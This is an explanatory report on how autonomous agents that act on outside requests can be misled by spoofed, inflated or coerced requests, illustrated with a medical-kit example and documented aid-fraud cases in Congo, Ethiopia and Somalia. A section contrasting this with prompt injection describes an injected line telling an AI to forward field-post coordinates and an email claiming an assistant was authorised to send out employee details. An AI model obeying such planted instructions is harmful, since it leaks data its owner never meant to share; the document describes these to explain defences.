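# Manipulation of autonomous agents that act on decentralised requests

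## How agents take tasks from requests, and how requests mislead them

A request-driven agent is a system that picks and carries out tasks in response to requests, without a person approving each task. The requesters may be people, organisations or other software agents, and whoever runs the system usually controls none of them. A customer-service program that pays refunds can work this way, and so could a program that decides which clinic gets the next truck of supplies. The design is attractive because people close to a problem know things about it that a central office does not. It also gives everyone who can send a message some influence over what the agent does next. Someone can therefore misdirect the agent without breaking into it, by sending a fake or exaggerated request, or by pressuring an honest person who sends a true one.

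An agent's owner has authority over it and can reconfigure it or switch it off. Most requesters are non-owners, who can send the agent messages but have no such authority. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study of AI agents, and warn against mistaking a displayed identity for verified authority.

### The request cycle

Suppose a relief organisation gives an agent 100 medical kits in a depot and the job of sending them to field posts. One morning three posts write in. Hill post reports 40 badly wounded people and asks for 40 kits. River post reports 30 wounded, a little less urgent, and asks for 30. Town post has 50 patients in stable condition and asks for 50. Together they want 120 kits. The agent goes through six steps:

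1. Receive the request. The agent reads each message and extracts the place, the type of need and the number of kits.
2. Identify the requester. It compares the sender's number or address with a list of known posts.
3. Judge need and urgency. Often it has only the requester's word: there are 40 wounded at Hill post because Hill post wrote so.
4. Rank the requests. Here the agent applies an allocation rule, meaning a rule that turns a set of requests into decisions about who gets what. In this example the rule is to serve the most urgent post in full, then the next, until the kits run out.
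5. Commit resources. Hill gets 40 kits, River 30, and Town the last 30. Once the trucks have left, the agent can't easily undo this.
6. Confirm delivery. The driver or the post sends a receipt, and the agent closes the request.

At three of these points (identity, need and delivery), the agent depends on what other people tell it, and some of those people gain from a particular answer. Ranking and dispatch are calculations on those inputs, so false inputs can produce wrong results even when the calculations are correct. One remedy is to check a request against evidence the requester does not control, such as a satellite image or a call to a second source. These checks take money or time, and wounded people may not be able to wait.

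### How an agent starts work unprompted

An ordinary chatbot runs when its user types, but an agent that serves strangers needs another trigger, and the simplest is a timer. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging accounts, stored memory and software tools, has a timer called a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software runs the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour under some login arrangements) and gives it a standing prompt, along with a short checklist if there is one. The model deals with anything that needs attention or alerts the owner, and otherwise returns a fixed reply that the software hides. Certain events, such as the end of a background job, can also trigger a run between check-ins.

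A stranger's message can become a task through the checklist. A sample that OpenClaw offered users in mid-2026 includes the line "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?" With that line in place, an email marked urgent that arrives at 10:05 sits unread until the 10:30 heartbeat. The model then opens the inbox, finds the email and, if the owner has given it the means and the permission, acts on it without any person intervening. The model selects the email because it is marked urgent, and the sender wrote that label.

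OpenClaw's current defaults are more cautious. The standard prompt tells the model to stick to its checklist and not to infer old tasks from earlier chats. An owner who wants regular inbox reviews has to set them up as separate scheduled jobs, and alerts go to the owner's direct messages. But the model can still replace its checklist during a heartbeat, so a request it copies there will come up again at every later heartbeat. The agents that Shapira and colleagues ran in early 2026 rarely started work on their own and mostly asked people for instructions. An owner who wants an agent to act on requests has to configure it to do so. The medical-kit agent, for example, would need a scheduled job that opens the inbox and standing permission to dispatch trucks.

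### Spoofed, inflated and coerced requests

A spoofed request comes from an invented or impersonated requester, or reports an event that did not happen. Suppose the agent receives a fourth message, signed "Bridge post", reporting 30 people bleeding and no kits left. If no Bridge post exists, or somebody else is writing in its name, the signature is false and the agent goes wrong when it identifies the requester. If the real Bridge post is reporting a clash that never took place, the agent goes wrong when it judges need. In each case, the agent puts Bridge first and sends it 30 kits, Hill and River get their 70, and Town gets nothing.

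In an inflated request, a real requester with some real need overstates the amount or the urgency. Suppose Town post has 50 stable patients but writes that it has 80 critical ones. Identification works as it should, and a visitor would find the post full of patients. The false number and the word "critical" enter at the judging step, and the ranking step then allocates 80 kits to Town, 20 to Hill and none to River. The word "critical" matters more here, because if Town had exaggerated only the number, it would have stayed last in the queue and received the same 30 kits as before. Which exaggeration works depends on the allocation rule, and exaggerating the number would have helped Town if the kits were divided in proportion to the amounts requested. Such exaggeration isn't always selfish, since staff who expect a short delivery may round up for their patients' sake.

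A coerced request is harder to place in the cycle because every statement in it may be true. A real requester with a real need makes it under pressure from someone who takes part of the benefit. Hill post has 40 wounded, asks for 40 kits and receives them, and the receipt is accurate. An hour later, the armed group that controls the road takes 15 of the kits, as it told the staff it would. This is diversion: aid ending up with people for whom it was not intended. It exploits the last step, since the agent's cycle ends at the handover and the group takes the kits afterwards. A better identity check or a better count of the wounded would not prevent it.

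Any local intermediary who controls access to recipients (a gatekeeper), even an unarmed one, can tax or steer what they receive. Coercion can also lead people to lie about how much they need. The staff at Hill, for example, might ask for 55 kits so that 40 remain after the group takes its 15.

The manipulations also differ in how the agent can respond once it discovers them. It can refuse a request from a post that does not exist without harming any patient, and it can reduce an inflated request to the amount needed. But if it refuses Hill post, 40 wounded people go without kits because of what someone else did to them.

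### The contrast with prompt injection and takeover

Most research on AI security has studied problems other than misleading requests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the field as centred on attacks against single models, notably prompt injection. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) defines prompt injection, roughly, as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. For example, a message to the medical-kit agent might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to forward the coordinates of all field posts to an outside address, which the agent's owner never wanted it to do.

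A spoofed request gets the agent to do what its owner wants, which is to send kits to posts that report wounded people. Deleting every instruction from a message would disable a prompt injection but not a spoofed request such as "Bridge post, thirty wounded, no kits left", which contains only statements of fact. An agent that never obeyed a stranger's command would still send the kits, since its job is to act on strangers' reports. Defences that teach a model to separate commands from information therefore don't stop spoofed requests.

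The distinction is less clear in practice. OpenAI reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than machines. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside system. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares such an agent to a support worker who can give refunds and whose customers sometimes invent problems or make threats. A customer who falsely reports that a refund never arrived has sent a spoofed request. A customer who makes threats is putting pressure on the agent, whereas the armed group at Hill post put pressure on the requester. OpenAI says that filters meant to catch such messages face "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", and often lack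 the context to solve it.

Manipulating an agent's requests is different from taking over the agent. An intruder who steals the owner's password or rewrites the allocation rule controls the agent, and an investigator can look for the break-in. An agent that receives a manipulated request does its normal job, but for the wrong person or in the wrong amount. There is no break-in to find, and the agent's log looks normal.

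### Where such agents work in late 2026

AI agents now run a few small shops and handle a good deal of customer service, where a misleading request can immediately cost the owner money. Personal assistants like OpenClaw read their owners' messages, and what they can do depends on which accounts the owner connects. Humanitarian organisations use AI widely but give it much less authority.

In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), a survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries, about 30% of respondents reported using AI agents. Only 9% described AI as widely integrated in their organisation, and 23% worked under a formal AI policy. In local organisations, which had the most daily users, only 13% did. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages probably overrepresent enthusiasts. The most common uses were writing,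 research and translation, and nothing in the survey suggests that the agents were handing out supplies.

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, has published unusually specific results from testing an AI assistant for Signpost, its information service for people in crises. Staff tested the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before any client saw an answer. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, Annan (2026) reports that the share of answers meeting the staff's standards rose from 52% to 77%. Nearly one in four still failed, so a person reviewed every response, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. The IRC has since piloted Signpost agents in eight countries, and in some places they answer users directly. These agents only give out information, so a person who deceives one can get a wrong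 answer or an answer meant for someone else, but can't cause a truck to be sent.

Triage software is closer to the medical-kit agent. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes tools that read incoming emails, situation reports and social media posts during a crisis and identify the location, urgency and type of need. They do the receiving step and part of the judging step. Utkar, who writes for Omdena, which supplies such systems, concedes that misinformation and informal phrasing make the sorting less accurate, and stresses that people check the output before anyone relies on it.

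Other parts of the cycle exist separately. The World Food Programme uses AI analysis of its partners' data to help decide where in Somalia to place food before conditions worsen (allAfrica, *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families*, 2026), but that system works from monitoring data, not requests. UN agencies are also testing remotely driven trucks (Geo News, *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, 2026). No organisation appears to have combined these parts into one agent that reads requests and commits supplies on its own authority.

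### The public record, and why human institutions come in

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of anyone defrauding an autonomous agent that allocates aid. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because hardly any exist. Two incidents from other fields are similar.

In July 2025 a San Francisco prankster, Riley Walz, got 50 people to order driverless Waymo taxis to the same dead-end street at the same moment. Nobody boarded, and each person paid a $5 no-show charge, SFist (2025) reported. The pile-up led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). The customers were real and the cars worked as designed, but the trips were fictitious. The disruption cost the participants about $250 in total.

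The other incident involved Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous trading agent with its own cryptocurrency, which had a habit of sending small sums to social media users who asked for help. In February 2026, one user wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed money for treatment. According to SolanaFloor, the agent tried to send a little over $300 in tokens but sent its entire holding of them. The OECD incident monitor entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), values the transfer at $441,000. The user's story, true or not, explains only the intended payment, and the agent sent the rest by mistake. The incident is therefore a poor example of fraud, but it illustrates fairly well how little evidence an agent may need before it sends money to someone who asks for help.

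Two odd incidents can't support conclusions about aid, and no research field has taken up the problem as a whole. Schroeder de Witt finds that even the narrower study of security among interacting AI agents is scattered across cybersecurity, game theory, distributed systems and several other disciplines. For decades, though, aid agencies and welfare offices have taken requests from people they do not control, ranked those requests and sent out goods, and investigators have sometimes traced where the goods went. Much of that experience should carry over to agents, because the same people would be making requests with the same reasons to exaggerate, and the armed group on the road to Hill post has no reason to care whether a person or a program sent the truck.

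Records from human institutions are a decent guide to what requesters attempt and why, but a poor guide to how often an AI agent would fall for it, because people and AI agents handle requests differently. An aid officer may know the district, recognise a voice or take a bribe. An AI agent may believe a story that the officer would dismiss, or catch a duplicate request that the officer would miss, and every copy of the agent shares its weaknesses.

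## Aid investigations: false alerts and inflated lists

Until 2019, aid agencies in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo ran a rapid-response programme that worked much like the medical-kit agent, except that people did every step. The region has many armed groups, and fighting often drives villagers from their homes at short notice. The UN's humanitarian coordination office and UNICEF set up the programme in 2005, with money set aside so that teams could act on a report of new displacement without first raising funds. By 2012 it had a budget of over $37 million and was the country's largest humanitarian programme after food aid, according to DARA's *External Evaluation of the Rapid Response to Population Movements (RRMP) Program* (2013).

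A case began when a community leader, an official or an aid worker raised an alert that people had fled. The agencies checked the alert and sent a team to assess needs. Staff then registered the displaced households and gave them cash, vouchers or household goods. The agencies did not control the people who raised alerts, and they had little way to tell from an office in the provincial capital whether anyone had fled.

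### The fraud in the Congo programme

In June 2020 The New Humanitarian, a news agency that covers crises, published an investigation into how local traders had been taking money from the programme. After a conflict or natural disaster, community leaders exaggerated the number of people who had left their homes, according to a passage from the investigation quoted in The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. The French news agency AFP, which saw an internal document on the case, reported that traders paid residents $10 each for their voter cards, which serve as identity papers in Congo. They also paid employees of Mercy Corps, one of the charities running the programme, $50 for every name the employees added to the list. On payment day the cardholders, or people standing in for them, collected an average of $120 each and handed it to the traders, who gave the local leaders a share.

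A trader therefore spent $60 on each name and got $120 back, less whatever the leaders took. The exaggerated alert made the extra names hard to notice, because 400 extra households would stand out in a place that had reported 300 displaced families but not in one that had reported 2,000.

The alert was an inflated request, because in many cases some people really had fled. Each purchased name was a spoofed request, because the displacement claimed under that name had never happened. The voter cards were genuine, so a clerk who checked a card against the list at the pay desk would have found a match even if the cardholder had never fled.

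Four business owners exposed the scheme in November 2018 when they walked into a Mercy Corps office in the Goma region and asked to pay $20,000 to a woman called Cynthia. In return, they wanted hundreds of names added to the list. At $50 each, the money would have bought 400. Nobody called Cynthia worked there, and staff sent the visitors to the internal audit department. An investigation found that at least 19 employees were involved. Mercy Corps dismissed staff who had taken part or had failed to report what they knew, though AFP reports that some of them later worked for other aid organisations.

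Mercy Corps and its partners lost about $639,000 in a few months, including $65,000 from the Danish Refugee Council. At the average payment, this total equals roughly 5,300 false claims. Mercy Corps confirmed the total to Holland, a Reuters reporter. Two larger estimates are less certain, and neither came with a published method. A senior Mercy Corps official, speaking anonymously, believed that other agencies in the programme had lost around $6 million over about two years, and an internal Mercy Corps document estimated that 20–30% of aid given as cash or vouchers "may have been diverted". The British government, which helped fund the programme, heard of the allegations in January 2019 and withdrew its money at once. The programme stopped operating that August.

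### Why the programme was easy to predict

After the Mercy Corps case, the aid agencies in Congo commissioned a wider study. Henze, Grünewald and Parmar (2020), in *Operational Review of Exposure to Corrupt Practices in Humanitarian Aid Implementation Mechanisms*, describe what a team of three international consultants and two Congolese researchers learned between January and April 2020. The team consulted 402 people, mostly in Kinshasa and three eastern provinces. The number of interviews is unclear because the report gives 185 in the main text, 235 in a footnote and 188 in an annex. Only 235 adds up to 402 when combined with the 167 focus group participants.

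The discrepancy matters little, because the review does not rest on counting answers. It matters more that about four in five interviewees worked for aid organisations or donors and only 3% came from communities receiving aid, although displaced people made up most of the focus groups. Organisations also withheld nearly all their internal audits and investigation files. The review is therefore best read as testimony from experienced insiders about how schemes work.

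Those insiders were especially critical of the way agencies checked alerts. The main test was whether three different sources had raised the alert, and nobody had to judge whether the sources were credible or independent of one another. A chief who wanted aid for a village could ask the schoolteacher and the head of the displaced people's committee to report the same thing. The agencies would then have three reports and still only one person's word. Worse, anyone who knew the rule knew exactly how much support a false alert needed. (A later section works out how much a second or third report is worth when the sources may be colluding.)

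Aid followed a needs assessment nearly every time, so the assessment rarely served as a second chance to reject a false alert. One informant put the earlier response rate at "almost 100%" and explained that a community used to automatic assistance only had to make sure an assessment took place. Raising a false alert takes time and favours, which people will hesitate to commit if the agency often refuses aid, but when it almost always agrees, the effort is very likely to succeed once the assessors have set out.

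Henze and colleagues could not separate the possible reasons why refusals were so rare. Assessors may have brought back manipulated findings that left managers little choice, managers may have lacked the time or skill to question them, or some managers may have been complicit in the fraud. Agencies also had money to spend within short funding cycles. Some agencies carried out the assessment and registered recipients together, so no one made a separate decision about whether to go ahead.

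Repeated fighting displaced people in the same areas, and the agencies kept returning with much the same questions and aid, so residents learned which answers led to help. Some asked why the teams bothered with questionnaires. A question about food stores is useful only if families with full stores answer it differently from families with empty ones. Once both groups know the qualifying answer, the assessor has to look in the store. Knowing the questionnaire doesn't make a family dishonest, since hungry families have every reason to learn it too.

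Each weakness made the others more useful to a trader, who could count on three phone calls to validate an alert, the assessment to release the aid, and a well-rehearsed household to pass the interview. The trader then only had to bribe the registration staff, at a fixed price per name, and nobody involved needed any technical skill.

Tablets and databases helped less than their users thought. Most agencies in eastern Congo collected data with open systems that let someone extract records from a device, change them and put them back before uploading. Head office then received a file with no sign of the change. Closed, cloud-based systems prevented this, but few agencies used them because uploads were slower.

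Ordinary audits were also a poor defence. Some informants called certain practices "audit proof", such as adding ghost recipients who met every criterion on paper. The same staff often faced the auditors year after year and knew what they would ask. Complaint hotlines brought in few reports of corruption, though some took thousands of calls a month, and none of the community members the team interviewed had ever used one.

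Henze and colleagues report a "clear correlation" between the risk of corruption and the speed of emergency aid. They give no measurements of either, so this is a judgement drawn from interviews. The link is plausible because a team with two days in a district will talk to fewer people than a team with ten. But slower aid means more nights without shelter for families who really have fled, and the review has no figures for the harm this would cause.

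It also warns about paying for information. During the Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, responders paid community leaders for news of the epidemic. Aid workers in the province told the team that residents had since begun asking for money before describing their community's needs. Paying for each report will also bring in more reports, including false ones.

To address these weaknesses, the review recommends that agencies score each alert by the type and number of its sources and by how well it fits the record of recent fighting. Assessors should speak to people who had no part in raising the alert. They should be suspicious when an alert surprises those who track the conflict, when several arrive from neighbouring places, when guides steer them to particular doors, or when everyone's story is too coherent. The agencies' anti-fraud task force in Goma had already started some of these measures,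 but the review contains no before-and-after comparison.

Software could take over part of that work. A program can compare every alert with years of security reports, which staff seldom have time to do, and nobody can bribe it. But because every copy of a program shares the same weaknesses, a trader who worked out a rule like "three sources" in one district could exploit it everywhere. Henze and colleagues advise agencies to keep changing their procedures for much the same reason, so that insiders can't learn to exploit them. A program would also still rely on the information entered by whoever carried the tablet from house to house.

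### Real recipients, stolen SIM cards

GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, lost money in the same region because its staff had stolen recipients' accounts. The families existed and qualified for help, nobody had exaggerated a need, and the charity sent each payment to the account in the family's name.

*Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), by the charity GiveDirectly, describes how some of its own staff diverted payments meant for recipients. A recipient normally takes a new SIM card to an independent mobile-money agent, who registers it in the recipient's name. In South Kivu the charity let its enrolment staff register the cards instead, to spare recipients a journey through an insecure area. Some staff registered a card in the recipient's name, kept it, and put a different card in the recipient's phone. Payments began in late August 2022,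 and many went to the cards the staff had kept. Mobile-money agents and former employees helped them move the money.

This case is probably the closest to what could happen to an AI agent, because the automated part worked. A payment system identifies a recipient only by account number, so whoever holds the card can collect the recipient's payments. More accurate judgements about which families were poor would have made no difference.

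GiveDirectly had five checks, carried out by different teams: a census, a separate registration visit, an audit before payment, another audit afterwards and a follow-up phone call. The conspirators, some of whom held senior posts in the country office, recruited local staff in every team and suppressed the evidence, including complaints from unpaid families. They also chose the most remote villages, where they expected few complaints. Like the three-source rule in the rapid-response programme, the five checks failed because the same group of people could control all of them, even though they looked independent.

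In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in another GiveDirectly programme, in nearby Ituri province, where payments had not yet started. That led the charity to look again at South Kivu, and the phone company's payment records confirmed the theft. Such records are an advantage of digital payment, because cash that a villager hands to a trader behind a distribution site leaves no comparable trail.

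*GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* (Beasley, 2023), published by the development news site Devex, reported an initial estimate of $900,000 lost from a $7 million programme. After a fuller investigation, GiveDirectly put the total loss for its Congo operations in 2022 at just under $1.2 million, including losses from other staff misconduct. It had recovered $11,500.

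GiveDirectly says the fraud was possible only because of the change to SIM registration. That is true, but the change was not enough on its own. The New Humanitarian's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts* reports that the charity's staff had also registered recipients' accounts in an earlier programme in Walungu, in the same province, where it detected no fraud. The difference may be due to who ran the office, or to luck. The same report casts doubt on the reason for the exception. Several recipients near Minova said they could reach a mobile-money shop safely, and they would have had to go to one anyway to withdraw their cash. A GiveDirectly spokesman replied that about a quarter of recipients lived one to two hours by motorcycle taxi from the nearest trading centre.

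The harm from missing payments went beyond the money stolen. One mother of six gave up her job carrying crates of drinks and borrowed money to start a business, expecting to repay the loan with the transfers. When none came, the lender took the title to her family's land, and her husband left. She told The New Humanitarian that she had contacted the charity's Goma office several times about the missing money. An honest person reading those complaints could have caught the fraud within weeks.

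GiveDirectly restarted payments in February 2024, beginning with one pilot village. Recipients now register their own cards with an agent, staff no longer move between the call centre and the field teams, and internal auditors run checks in each village before any money goes out. In September 2024 the charity expected all 5,191 families in the programme to be receiving payments by the end of the year, and it was repaying those whose money had been stolen.

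### Food against a headcount in Ethiopia

In Congo the agencies at least had recipients' names, but in Ethiopia, before June 2023, the World Food Programme (WFP) often had only totals. Regional governments chose the households and told WFP how many people to feed in each district. WFP delivered food for that number to the local authorities, who handed it out. The agency had little idea who the recipients were, according to the WFP Office of the Inspector General's *Internal Audit of WFP Operations in Ethiopia* (2025). In many places community leaders collected the food on behalf of households and shared it out by their own criteria.

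A total is much harder to check than a list of names. With a list of 10,000 people, an inspector can visit 50 chosen at random and estimate how many of the rest are real, but a total doesn't identify anyone to visit. Inflating a total is also the simplest way to inflate a request, because the official who reports it doesn't have to invent any people.

The United States paid for much of this food through its aid agency, USAID, whose own oversight was weak. In September 2021, with famine threatening, USAID's humanitarian bureau adopted what it called a "no regrets" approach and expanded aid into areas it knew it could not monitor properly. USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) reports that three officials were left overseeing 15 food grants worth more than $1.4 billion, and that one of them handled ten of these grants and 30 others. The bureau learned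 what was happening on the ground mainly through video calls with WFP and Catholic Relief Services, the two organisations delivering the food, and did little to verify what they told it.

Staff resumed regular visits to Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in February 2023, after a peace agreement. In March they found that people were diverting food aid on a large scale and selling it in local markets. USAID stopped food aid to Tigray on 3 May and to the whole country on 7 June. On further visits, staff found diversion in six of Ethiopia's eleven regions and one of its two self-governing cities. Deliveries did not resume until November.

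The inspectors think better remote monitoring would probably have exposed the problem sooner. Bureau officials had reasons not to hire outside monitors, since the work would have been dangerous and planning and procurement could together take more than two years. But they never completed the assessment that their own guidance required, and one admitted that hiring monitors was "just not a priority" while they were trying to get food out.

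WFP paused its own relief and refugee food aid in June 2023 and then took over much of the process. Its auditors set out who led each step before and after:

| Step | Before June 2023 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many people need food | Government, with extra WFP surveys | Government, with extra WFP surveys |
| Choosing areas | Government | Government |
| Choosing households | Regional governments | WFP and non-governmental organisations, with local communities |
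| Keeping the list | Regional governments, by manual systems | WFP, in a digital register with biometrics |
| Handing out relief food | Government and non-governmental organisations | Non-governmental organisations |

In the first phase, WFP registered 1.7 million households, or about 10.2 million people. Its partners drew up initial lists using criteria that communities had helped apply, and WFP checked the lists through local contacts and door-to-door visits. If errors (people wrongly included or left out) exceeded 15% of the households on the list, the selection had to be redone. WFP's trucks now carry GPS, and staff record deliveries and handovers electronically.

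These are large improvements, but the starting number still comes from the government, and the quality of needs data was one of the auditors' four high-priority findings. The auditors also found that as many as seven data collectors in the new registration shared one device on a single day, and some used more than ten devices, which makes it harder to trace a false entry to the person who typed it. School meals and nutrition programmes, which reach about 40% of the people WFP assists in Ethiopia, did not get the full set of controls. WFP estimated that the changes and the pause added $88.9 million to its costs, and 71% of that was the recurring expense of working through non-governmental organisations instead of regional governments.

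WFP food still turned up in markets afterwards. Many families had sold or bartered part of their ration to get soap, clean water or transport, or to have their maize milled. A sack of WFP grain on a market stall may therefore have been stolen, or sold by a family that received it as aid. An agent that treated market sales as proof of fraud would cut off these families as well as thieves. The auditors criticised WFP for not clearly defining the difference between resale and diversion.

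That confusion helps explain why two official bodies seem to disagree about what happened. USAID reported widespread diversion. WFP's investigators, who looked into three regions, found no evidence that WFP employees or partner organisations had run a large-scale scheme to divert food before distribution, and pointed to substantial resale afterwards. But the investigators' mandate does not cover incidents in which local authorities or community leaders appear responsible, and those were the people who had controlled the lists. Their finding is good evidence about WFP's own staff and says much less about whether the headcounts were honest. (Extortion from families who had already received their food, in Ethiopia and in Somalia, belongs to the next section.)

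### How the frauds surfaced, and what loss rates measure

The Congo scheme was exposed when someone offered a bribe to the wrong person. Newly hired auditors exposed the theft at GiveDirectly, and in Ethiopia the discovery came only after a peace agreement. If the traders had been a little more careful, Mercy Corps might have kept paying for another year. Frauds that were better run or ended quietly leave no investigation to read, so nobody can tell from the exposed cases how common such schemes are.

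None of Henze and colleagues' informants knew of a second scheme like the one in the rapid-response programme, but the team declined to conclude that it was the only one. Their caution seems right, since the same informants described practices that auditors could not detect and reprisals against people who spoke up.

Published loss rates don't resolve the question either. Holland cites studies from a network of cash-aid organisations in which losses averaged around 2% for cash aid, compared with up to 50% for some other forms of aid. GiveDirectly quotes a former head of counter-fraud at Oxfam GB who put typical losses at 2–5% of an organisation's income. The Mercy Corps document's figure of 20–30% is far higher, but it concerns a programme in which investigators already knew fraud had taken place.

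The same theft can look small or severe depending on the total it is compared with. GiveDirectly's loss in Congo was 0.8% of the money it delivered worldwide in 2022. In the South Kivu programme, however, 1,900 of 5,191 families, more than one in three, had their first five months of payments stolen. An owner who monitored only an agent's overall error rate could easily miss a loss concentrated in one district.

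Reports of fraud also rise when an organisation gets better at looking for it. One international charity told Henze and colleagues that allegations had risen 70% after it gave staff and communities several ways to report abuse and began investigating every claim. It had also started receiving reports of fraud at other aid organisations, which it passed on to them.

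## Aid investigations: extortion from real recipients

Suppose an aid agency sends $100 to a woman who fled a drought and now lives in a camp in Mogadishu, Somalia. She qualifies for help, and the money reaches her own phone. The next day she gives $50 to the person who runs the camp, who told her when she arrived that residents who refuse to share their aid have to leave. Unlike the frauds in Congo, this scheme doesn't depend on false names or stolen SIM cards, so it works even when the agency pays the right person and all its records are accurate.

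The half-and-half split is the most common one that the researchers Majid and Adan recorded in Mogadishu and the city of Baidoa. Their study for the Somali Cash Consortium, *Role of Gatekeepers in Somalia* (2024), drew on 59 interviews and five focus groups in five towns. Of the woman's $50, $10 would go on rent for the land, $10 on security, and $10 to the local authority or to people working for a charity or UN agency. The camp owner would keep the remaining $20.

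Residents call the person who runs a camp its "owner", although the owner usually rents the plot. Setting up a camp costs between $1,000 and $5,000, including an advance to the landowner, a registration fee and a few latrines. The owner expects to earn this back from the residents' aid. Aid workers in Somalia usually mean camp owners when they talk about gatekeepers, but officials, clan elders and agency staff can also steer aid, and several of them often work together.

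### The confidential UN review

Between 2021 and 2023, Somalia had its worst drought in 40 years. Humanitarian funding more than doubled in 2022, to over $2.3 billion (Steets, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2025, *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia*). The unit that managed fraud risk for the UN was understaffed at the time, and its top post was vacant for up to 18 months. After reports of extortion in the camps, the UN Secretary-General ordered an investigation. UN bodies in Somalia and an independent firm divided the work.

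The resulting report, dated July 2023, is still confidential. Its findings are known mainly through journalists who saw copies and through later evaluations. Even Steets and colleagues, whom the UN and its partners had engaged to evaluate the whole drought response, never got access to it. Lynch (2023) gave the first account in *UN probes pay-for-aid scam in Somalia*, reporting that landowners, clan leaders, police and other local authorities had imposed a system of taxes on aid recipients and threatened to arrest, beat or deny aid to people who refused to pay.

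Reuters also obtained a copy, and its story, published by TimesLIVE as *EU temporarily holds back food aid in Somalia* (2023), adds that investigators collected data at 55 sites for displaced people and found aid diversion at all of them. Residents said they had to pay up to half of their cash assistance. Some aid workers colluded with the gatekeepers and took a share.

A result of 55 out of 55 is strong evidence that the practice was common across camps, but little evidence of how much money the gatekeepers took. A site counts the same whether one family paid or all of them did, and the investigators did not try to estimate a total. The best-known phrase in the report, that diversion was "widespread and systemic", was based on the independent assessment. UN bodies were more cautious about the scale, according to U4's *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a research summary from an anti-corruption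 centre. The UN had an obvious interest in a lower estimate, but outsiders can't tell whether its caution was justified without the data.

Other sources give rough estimates of the cut. In a 2022 survey of people who received cash or vouchers, 34% said a community leader or another prominent person had asked them to share their aid. Ibrahim (2023), in *Overcoming power imbalances*, took the results to eight focus groups for Ground Truth Solutions, an organisation that collects recipients' views. Participants put the cut at between 5% and 50%. A study of camps in Galkayo, cited by U4, found that residents kept only a third of the aid, while gatekeepers got another third and local officials got the rest. The practice long predates the drought. In 2003, someone in the port of Kismayo told researchers that gatekeepers took as much as 75% of the aid delivered to camps.

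### Three points of pressure

The pressure can begin before anyone asks for aid. Camp owners told Majid and Adan that they paid brokers to persuade people in villages and other camps to move in, and that they fed new arrivals for the first week. Some gatekeepers sent trucks into drought areas to collect people, according to Devex's *The ‘Gatekeepers’ to providing aid in Somalia*. The owners then lobbied charities hard, since a camp without aid loses money. New residents had to agree to look desperate when aid workers visited, and to leave if they disobeyed the owner or talked about the payments.

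An assessor who visits such a camp will find people in real need, but the owner has chosen where they live and coached them on what to show visitors. An agent that sent aid wherever the largest number of displaced people reported hunger would reward owners for gathering them there. Steets and colleagues found that the drought response attracted people to informal camps, where many lived in precarious conditions.

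Gatekeepers can also decide who gets to ask for aid. Agencies often let camp managers draw up the lists of recipients, and the UN investigators found that managers favoured members of dominant clans, the kinship groups that organise much of Somali life, and excluded minorities. An official in Belet Hawa, a border town, described to Majid and Adan how aid cards for 1,000 households might be divided. The charity would take 200 cards to satisfy clans and perhaps the armed group Al-Shabaab. The local authority would want another 200, and village and camp leaders 100 to 200 more, leaving 400 to 500 for the intended families. The official said most of the missing cards still went to people, though not always those on the original list.

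Those numbers are one official's illustration, not measurements, but they show a weakness in the usual check, which is to ask recipients afterwards whether anyone took a share. Families in Belet Hawa who receive a card pay nothing, so their answers would suggest an honest programme, and nobody would interview the families who never got one. An AI agent that waits for requests would miss the same families, because it doesn't hear from people whom a gatekeeper keeps off the list.

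USAID Office of Inspector General's *Ethiopia* (2026), a fraud alert from February, describes numerous reports that community leaders in Ethiopia's Oromia, Afar and Tigray regions demanded payment before people could join an aid programme. Some leaders falsely claimed that the money was for political or holiday funds, and aid organisation staff were reportedly present on some of these occasions. According to other reports, eligible people were removed from the lists during verification, and leaders or programme staff gave their places to ineligible people who had been asked for bribes. Leaders and staff also threatened to remove anyone who complained.

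These are allegations, and the inspectors did not publish a count of them. If they are accurate, corrupt leaders could have used a procedure meant to catch false recipients to remove real ones. The alert also covers Tigray, where the discovery of food diversion in 2023 led the United States to suspend food aid. The inspectors concluded that the disaster policy the Ethiopian government drafted afterwards appears ineffective at preventing such exploitation.

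The third point comes after delivery, when the gatekeeper collects a share of the cash. Some take the whole voucher and control how much food its holder gets, according to Ecofin Agency's summary of Lynch's reporting. UN officials called the entire problem "post-delivery aid diversion", but researchers cited by U4 object that the name is misleading because gatekeepers gain their influence much earlier. The objection seems right. A camp owner needs a say in the list to threaten a family with removal from it, and control of the land to threaten eviction, so guards at the payment point would stop neither threat.

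### Why cash, biometrics and complaint lines did not end it

After revelations of food theft during the 2011 famine, agencies in Somalia moved most of their aid to cash, which usually goes straight to a recipient's phone. Recipients generally approve. When Ibrahim's focus groups discussed how to stop diversion, nobody proposed going back to food, which passes through more hands and is easy to sell. One man said that money "cannot be corrupted" because everyone gets it on their own phone. That may have been true in his camp, but elsewhere camp owners waited for the transfer to arrive and then demanded money from recipients. Cash is also easier than food for an extortionist to handle, because it needs no truck, warehouse or buyer.

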